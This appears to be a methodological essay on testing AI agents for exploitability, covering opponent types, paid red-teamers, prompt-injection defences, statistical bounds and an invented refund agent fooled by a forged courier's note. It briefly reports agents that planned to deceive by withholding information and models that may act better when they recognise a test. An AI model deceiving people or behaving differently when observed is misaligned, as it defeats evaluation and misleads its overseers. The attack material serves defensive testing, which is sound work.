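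Testers often list only the moves that their software can easily record. *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, describes a simulation in which agents running on GPT-5.4 gathered resources and could message each other or stay silent. In 61% to 93% of the rounds in which an agent had planned to deceive, it sent no deceptive message and withheld information instead. A test that only checked messages for lies would have missed these cases. A customer seeking a refund could also withhold information, for example by not mentioning that the courier has already compensated her.

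Data-cleaning rules can also remove moves. Wang and colleagues excluded games in which a player's reply did not contain a valid action. That makes sense in a study of bargaining, but someone who can confuse a live agent into sending garbled replies may profit from doing so.

Gaming an AI system can take money, time, and a search for a trick that works, and it can lead to the loss of an account. A test that leaves out any of these burdens exaggerates the threat. It can also understate the threat if it overlooks an easy way to avoid one, such as opening a free new account.

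### Honest use, no deal or equilibrium

Honest use is a good benchmark for refunds and scores, where someone can work out afterwards what the right decision was. For bargaining, a suitable benchmark is the outcome without a deal, because either side can walk away. Equilibrium play suits auctions and other games small enough to solve. The typical mistake is to pick whichever benchmark makes the system look best. For example, the hardened bargaining agents did well compared with no deal but poorly compared with an equal split.

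Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, measured six recent models against equilibrium play. In the game, the row player wants to match the column player's choice, and the column player wants to avoid a match. One version had these payoffs, in hypothetical dollars:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row 80, Column 10 | Row 10, Column 20 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row 10, Column 20 | Row 20, Column 10 |

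In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time, which leaves Column with no reason to prefer either side. When the six models reasoned before answering and had no source of random numbers, they all went for the 80-dollar prize instead, each playing Top at least 95% of the time in this version. In many replies, the models worked out the equilibrium correctly but still argued for a single choice.

If a model playing Row always chooses Top, Column can exploit it by always choosing Right. Column then gets 20 dollars a round instead of the 15 it averages in equilibrium, while the model's owner gets 10 instead of 18.75. A tester who reported only Column's gain of 5 dollars would understate the owner's loss of 8.75.

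### Five kinds of opponent

| Opponent | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attacks | Checking cheaply that old problems have not returned | Nobody designed the attacks for this system |
| Trained exploiter | Games with clear payoffs that a computer can repeat many times | Needs a great deal of practice against the system |
| Language-model search | Agents that read and write messages | Finds only what the attacking model can think of |
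| Paid human testers | Complicated systems and unusual tricks | Expensive, with few repetitions |
| Field trial | Learning what real customers do | Causes real losses, and skilled cheats may stay hidden |

The choice of opponents can reverse the verdict, because a system that beats some opponents may lose to others. *Beyond Reasoning* reports that in two-player games of Liar's Poker, one program won 19 dollars per 100 hands from GPT-4.1 and 9 dollars from OpenAI's o3, but lost 12 dollars to an exploiter trained to beat it. It also lost 4 dollars per 100 hands to former Wall Street players, though they played only 100 hands in total, too few to tell who was better.

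People are still valuable testers of systems that read text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest with $20,000 in prizes for attacking protected AI agents. It also notes that people often do better than automated methods when a system is complex or its defences change.

Testers need a reason to keep trying, so their pay should depend partly on success. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a study of training models to put higher-priority instructions first, hired 127 remote workers and let them refine their attacks. On top of base pay, it offered a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task.

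Field trials such as Anthropic's office shop can reveal tricks that nobody in a laboratory considered. The system's owner can limit the damage by starting with a few customers and capping total losses.

### Optimising, defending and starting again

An opponent often needs a lot of practice before it can exploit a model. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to earn as much as it could from GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model whose behaviour stayed fixed. The small model did badly at first and began to exploit the larger one only after about 50 training steps, so a tester who stopped at step 40 would have missed the weakness.

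Varying how the opponent is built also helps. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) built three opponents, each by a different method, and counted only the most successful. *Beyond Reasoning* also tried an exploiter with a network four times as wide, which did no better, so network size probably didn't limit the original exploiter.

Picking the best of many opponents can exaggerate a model's weakness, just as picking the best of many versions of a model can inflate its leaderboard rating. The tester should therefore score the chosen opponent on new games. Foster did this by using half of a model's replies to choose the opponent's best move, then calculating that move's earnings against the other half.

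Once opponents have found a weakness, the owner can change the system, limit what it can do, or raise the opponents' costs. Making a defence available does not ensure that it works. Foster offered six models a random-number tool. When told exactly what probabilities to use, all six followed them closely with the tool's help. In the game, they could choose whether to use it. Gemma 4 drew a number in 98% of decisions when the prizes were balanced but only 7% when one prize was larger, and it remained easy to exploit. Where the right probabilities are known, Foster suggests giving them to the model along with the tool.

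Defences also have to leave the system useful, since a refund agent that rejects every claim would never lose money to a liar.

The last step is to optimise new opponents against the defended system, because a defence may stop only the attacks that inspired it, as happened in Go. Testing against an unfamiliar opponent is useful but not enough. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trained agents to protect the interests of the people they represent, using one Qwen model as the opponent, and then tested them against Claude Haiku 4.5, which they had not faced in training. The size of the improvement did depend on the opponent. But nobody had trained Haiku to beat these agents, so an opponent optimised against them might do better.

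*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* used a training method called Advantage Alignment to produce agents that reciprocate cooperation, then tested their robustness by training a new exploiter against them. The exploiter ended up cooperating, because nothing else it tried earned a higher reward.

### What a failed search can prove

A search for exploits gives only a lower bound on exploitability, even if it finds nothing, because a better opponent might succeed. Chance also makes that bound uncertain. An attack that fails in all 20 trials could still have a true success rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 failures in a row.

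Foster's results show how much an opponent might still be able to gain when a search fails to find a way to exploit a model. The table gives an opponent's gain as a percentage of its equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all versions of the game. The last column gives the range of gains consistent with the data for an opponent who knows each model's exact probabilities.

| Model | No random numbers | Random numbers available | Fully informed opponent, random numbers available |
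|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8 | −1.5 | 0 to 14.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6 | 3.7 | 0 to 18.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5 | 3.9 | 0 to 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9 | 6.6 | 0 to 15.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1 | 11.1 | 6.3 to 16.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2 | 13.7 | 8.7 to 18.8 |

With the tool available, the fitted opponent gained nothing measurable from Haiku, but a fully informed one might gain up to 14.3%. Foster could calculate this upper limit because the opponent has only two moves, so the model's probabilities are the only unknown. An opponent who can write anything to an agent has far too many moves to list, so a limit can't be calculated this way.

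A proof can give an upper bound on an agent's expected loss when a computer can check every move. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* does this for small card and dice games. Before its agent adopts a strategy, a program works out an opponent's best possible response and rejects the strategy if the expected loss exceeds a set budget. In 36,000 test hands, the agent never played a strategy that exceeded the budget. The guarantee covers opponents who know the strategy, but it applies to average losses, so the agent can still lose more in an unlucky run. It also holds only if the agent plays exactly the strategy that the program checked.

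This approach soon becomes impractical as games grow. Shadarevian and colleagues could solve only 27 of their 50 card games, and most of the others were too large for one computer.

*Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) shows that a small error in copying a good human negotiator doesn't by itself guarantee that an agent is strategically robust. The agent may copy the expert almost perfectly in ordinary negotiations and still fail in a situation the expert never entered, and an opponent can steer it there. The paper derives upper bounds only under an extra condition that limits how abruptly an opponent's best response can change.

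For most deployed agents, an upper bound comes in practice from a fixed limit in ordinary software. If a shop's payment system won't pay out more than 500 dollars a day without a staff check, unchecked refunds can't exceed that amount, whatever anyone writes to the agent. The bound fails if the software has a bug or if customers can also deceive the staff.

Testers can also check how well their search finds flaws. For a tiny version of poker, *AlphaExploitem* (2026) calculates exactly the most that anyone could win from an opponent and reports an agent's winnings against that opponent as a share of that maximum. A search that gets close to the maximum in small games deserves more trust in large ones. A tester could plant a known flaw in a refund agent and see whether the search finds it.

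### Why skill and cooperation scores measure something else

GENSTRAT is mainly a test of skill. Shadarevian and colleagues generated 50 betting games and had twelve language models play more than 40,000 matches. GPT-6 Astra came first, about 3.3 chips a game ahead of Llama 3.3 70B, which came last. A high rank means a model does well against the other models, none of which had practised against it.

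The five strongest models tested also broke even against optimal play on the 27 solved games. They may still be exploitable, since even a player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors breaks even against optimal play.

The models did have a weakness of this kind, since none of them randomised as optimal play requires. When GPT-6 Astra got the same question ten times, its answer varied at only 9% of the points where it should have mixed its choices. Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that an opponent could exploit this to gain only about 0.02 chips a deal against GPT-6 Astra and 0.06 against the top models on average. But the estimate assumes that the models play optimally everywhere else.

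Other benchmarks measure cooperation. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, such as an arms race between two countries. On average, the models failed 39% of the time to choose the action that is best for both sides combined.

Many of the scenarios are prisoner's dilemmas, in which each side gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98% of these and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. A high score is reassuring if the concern is an arms race between AI systems. But an opponent can exploit a model that always cooperates by defecting every time, so in this game a model with a perfect score is as exploitable as possible. A model that always defects can't be exploited, but it misses the gains from cooperation.

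### An invented refund agent

In an invented example, a tester spends 2,000 dollars searching for weaknesses in a shop's refund agent and finds that a forged courier's note can get it to overpay by 40 dollars. The note works in 70 of 100 new attempts, so the shop loses an average of 28 dollars per attempt. Each attempt costs the attacker 3 dollars, which leaves an average profit of 25 dollars. An attacker who had paid for the same search would recover the 2,000 dollars after 80 attempts.

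Now suppose that the shop allows five claims per customer and that a new identity costs 30 dollars. This adds 6 dollars to the cost of each attempt and cuts the profit to 19. The search now pays off after 106 attempts, so the limit slows the criminal down but leaves the trick profitable. A limit of one claim per customer would make it unprofitable, because each attempt would cost 33 dollars and bring in only 28. But the shop would then also turn away an honest customer whose second parcel arrives broken.

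These figures apply only to the person who paid for the search, not to anyone who copies the trick. If the shop notices and fixes the problem after 50 attempts, the criminal has lost 750 dollars.

The shop decides to have the agent compare every note with the courier's own records. The tester repeats the old attack, then spends another 2,000 dollars on a fresh search, which finds a different trick. A report could present the results like this, with 95% intervals in brackets:

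| | Before the defence | Defended, old opponent | Defended, fresh opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in 100 attempts | 70 | 2 | 30 |
| Shop's loss per attempt | $28 (24 to 32) | $0.80 (0 to 3) | $12 (8 to 16) |
| Opponent's cost per attempt | $3 | $3 | $4 |
| Opponent's profit per attempt | $25 | −$2.20 | $8 |
| Search budget | $2,000 | No new search | $2,000 |
| Attempts needed to recover it | 80 | – | 250 |
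| Honest claims wrongly refused | 1% | 4% | 4% |

Against the old opponent, the defence appears to remove 97% of the loss. Against a fresh one, it removes 57%.

Whether the defence is worthwhile depends on how common the attacks are. Suppose the shop gets 1,000 claims a month, 50 of them from opponents like the fresh one, and loses 20 dollars in business for each customer it wrongly refuses. The defence then saves 800 dollars a month compared with the original loss of 28 dollars per attempt, and costs 570 dollars in lost business. With only 30 attempts a month, it would cost more than it saved.

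### Reporting effort and uncertainty

An attack success rate means little without knowing how much effort the attackers made, so *IH-Challenge* reports how many attempts its testers made per task. The testers made more attempts against the better-protected models and succeeded less often, so giving up sooner can't explain the lower success rate.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment (2026)* reports that successful attacks on its defended model took a median of 19 rounds of optimisation, compared with 11 for an earlier defence. This is real progress, but it would hardly deter someone who pays a few cents per round. Reporting the cost of the attack in dollars makes this easier to see, and is also more consistent, since a round means something different for each attack.

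Results from small samples can look more certain than they are. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the same bad split in all 20 of Wang and colleagues' test games, so their 95% interval for the attacker's profit runs from 65.0 to 65.0. But 20 acceptances out of 20 are consistent with a true acceptance rate of 86%. Against GPT-5.2, the attacker's average profit was 39.1, with an interval from 25.3 to 52.9. That interval is too wide to show that GPT-5.2 resists exploitation better than Kimi-K2, against which the attacker made 42.4. Wang and colleagues also label these as intervals for the increase in profit, although they are centred on the profit itself.

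### Unknown payoffs, artificial people and public tests

Owners seldom know exactly what an attack is worth to an opponent or how much it costs, but a rough range is often enough. If each attempt on the undefended refund agent cost 10 dollars instead of 3, the search would pay off after 112 attempts instead of 80, and the shop should fix the problem in either case. When a decision depends on the exact cost, the owner may be able to measure it, as Björkegren and colleagues did with phone users in Kenya. Some harms, such as leaking a customer's address, are hard to value in dollars, and a report can list them separately.

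A more serious objection is that simulated opponents may not behave like people. In an earlier experiment with the same relative payoffs as the game above, 96% of human row players chose Top. Language models that reasoned before answering chose it about as often. But when Foster had Nemotron answer immediately, it chose Top only 55% of the time, compared with 97% when it reasoned. A tester who uses a model to simulate customers could therefore get a different result just by turning reasoning on or off.

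Testers use an optimised opponent to find out what a determined person could achieve. To estimate total losses, the owner also needs to know how many people will try, and has to get that number from field trials or past claims. If 5% of claims are attempts to game the system, and these cost 28 dollars each on average, the loss averages 1.40 dollars across all claims.

Developers can also inflate a model's score on a published test by training it on the test's attacks. Generating new material helps by preventing the model from memorising solutions, although a developer could still train it on material of the same type. When Shadarevian and colleagues drew ten new games, the models' results closely matched predictions based on the original 50.

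A model might also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Cobben and colleagues looked for signs of this in ten models' written reasoning and found them in only 0.34% of samples on average. Their check would miss a model that recognised the test but showed no sign of it in its written reasoning.

When measuring exploitability, new opponents matter more than new games. A tester can publish the method, budget and results, keep successful attacks private until the developer has fixed the weaknesses, and optimise new opponents for each version of the system. The developer then has no fixed set of attacks to train against. Opponents built the same way may still share blind spots, so the tester should also change the method occasionally.
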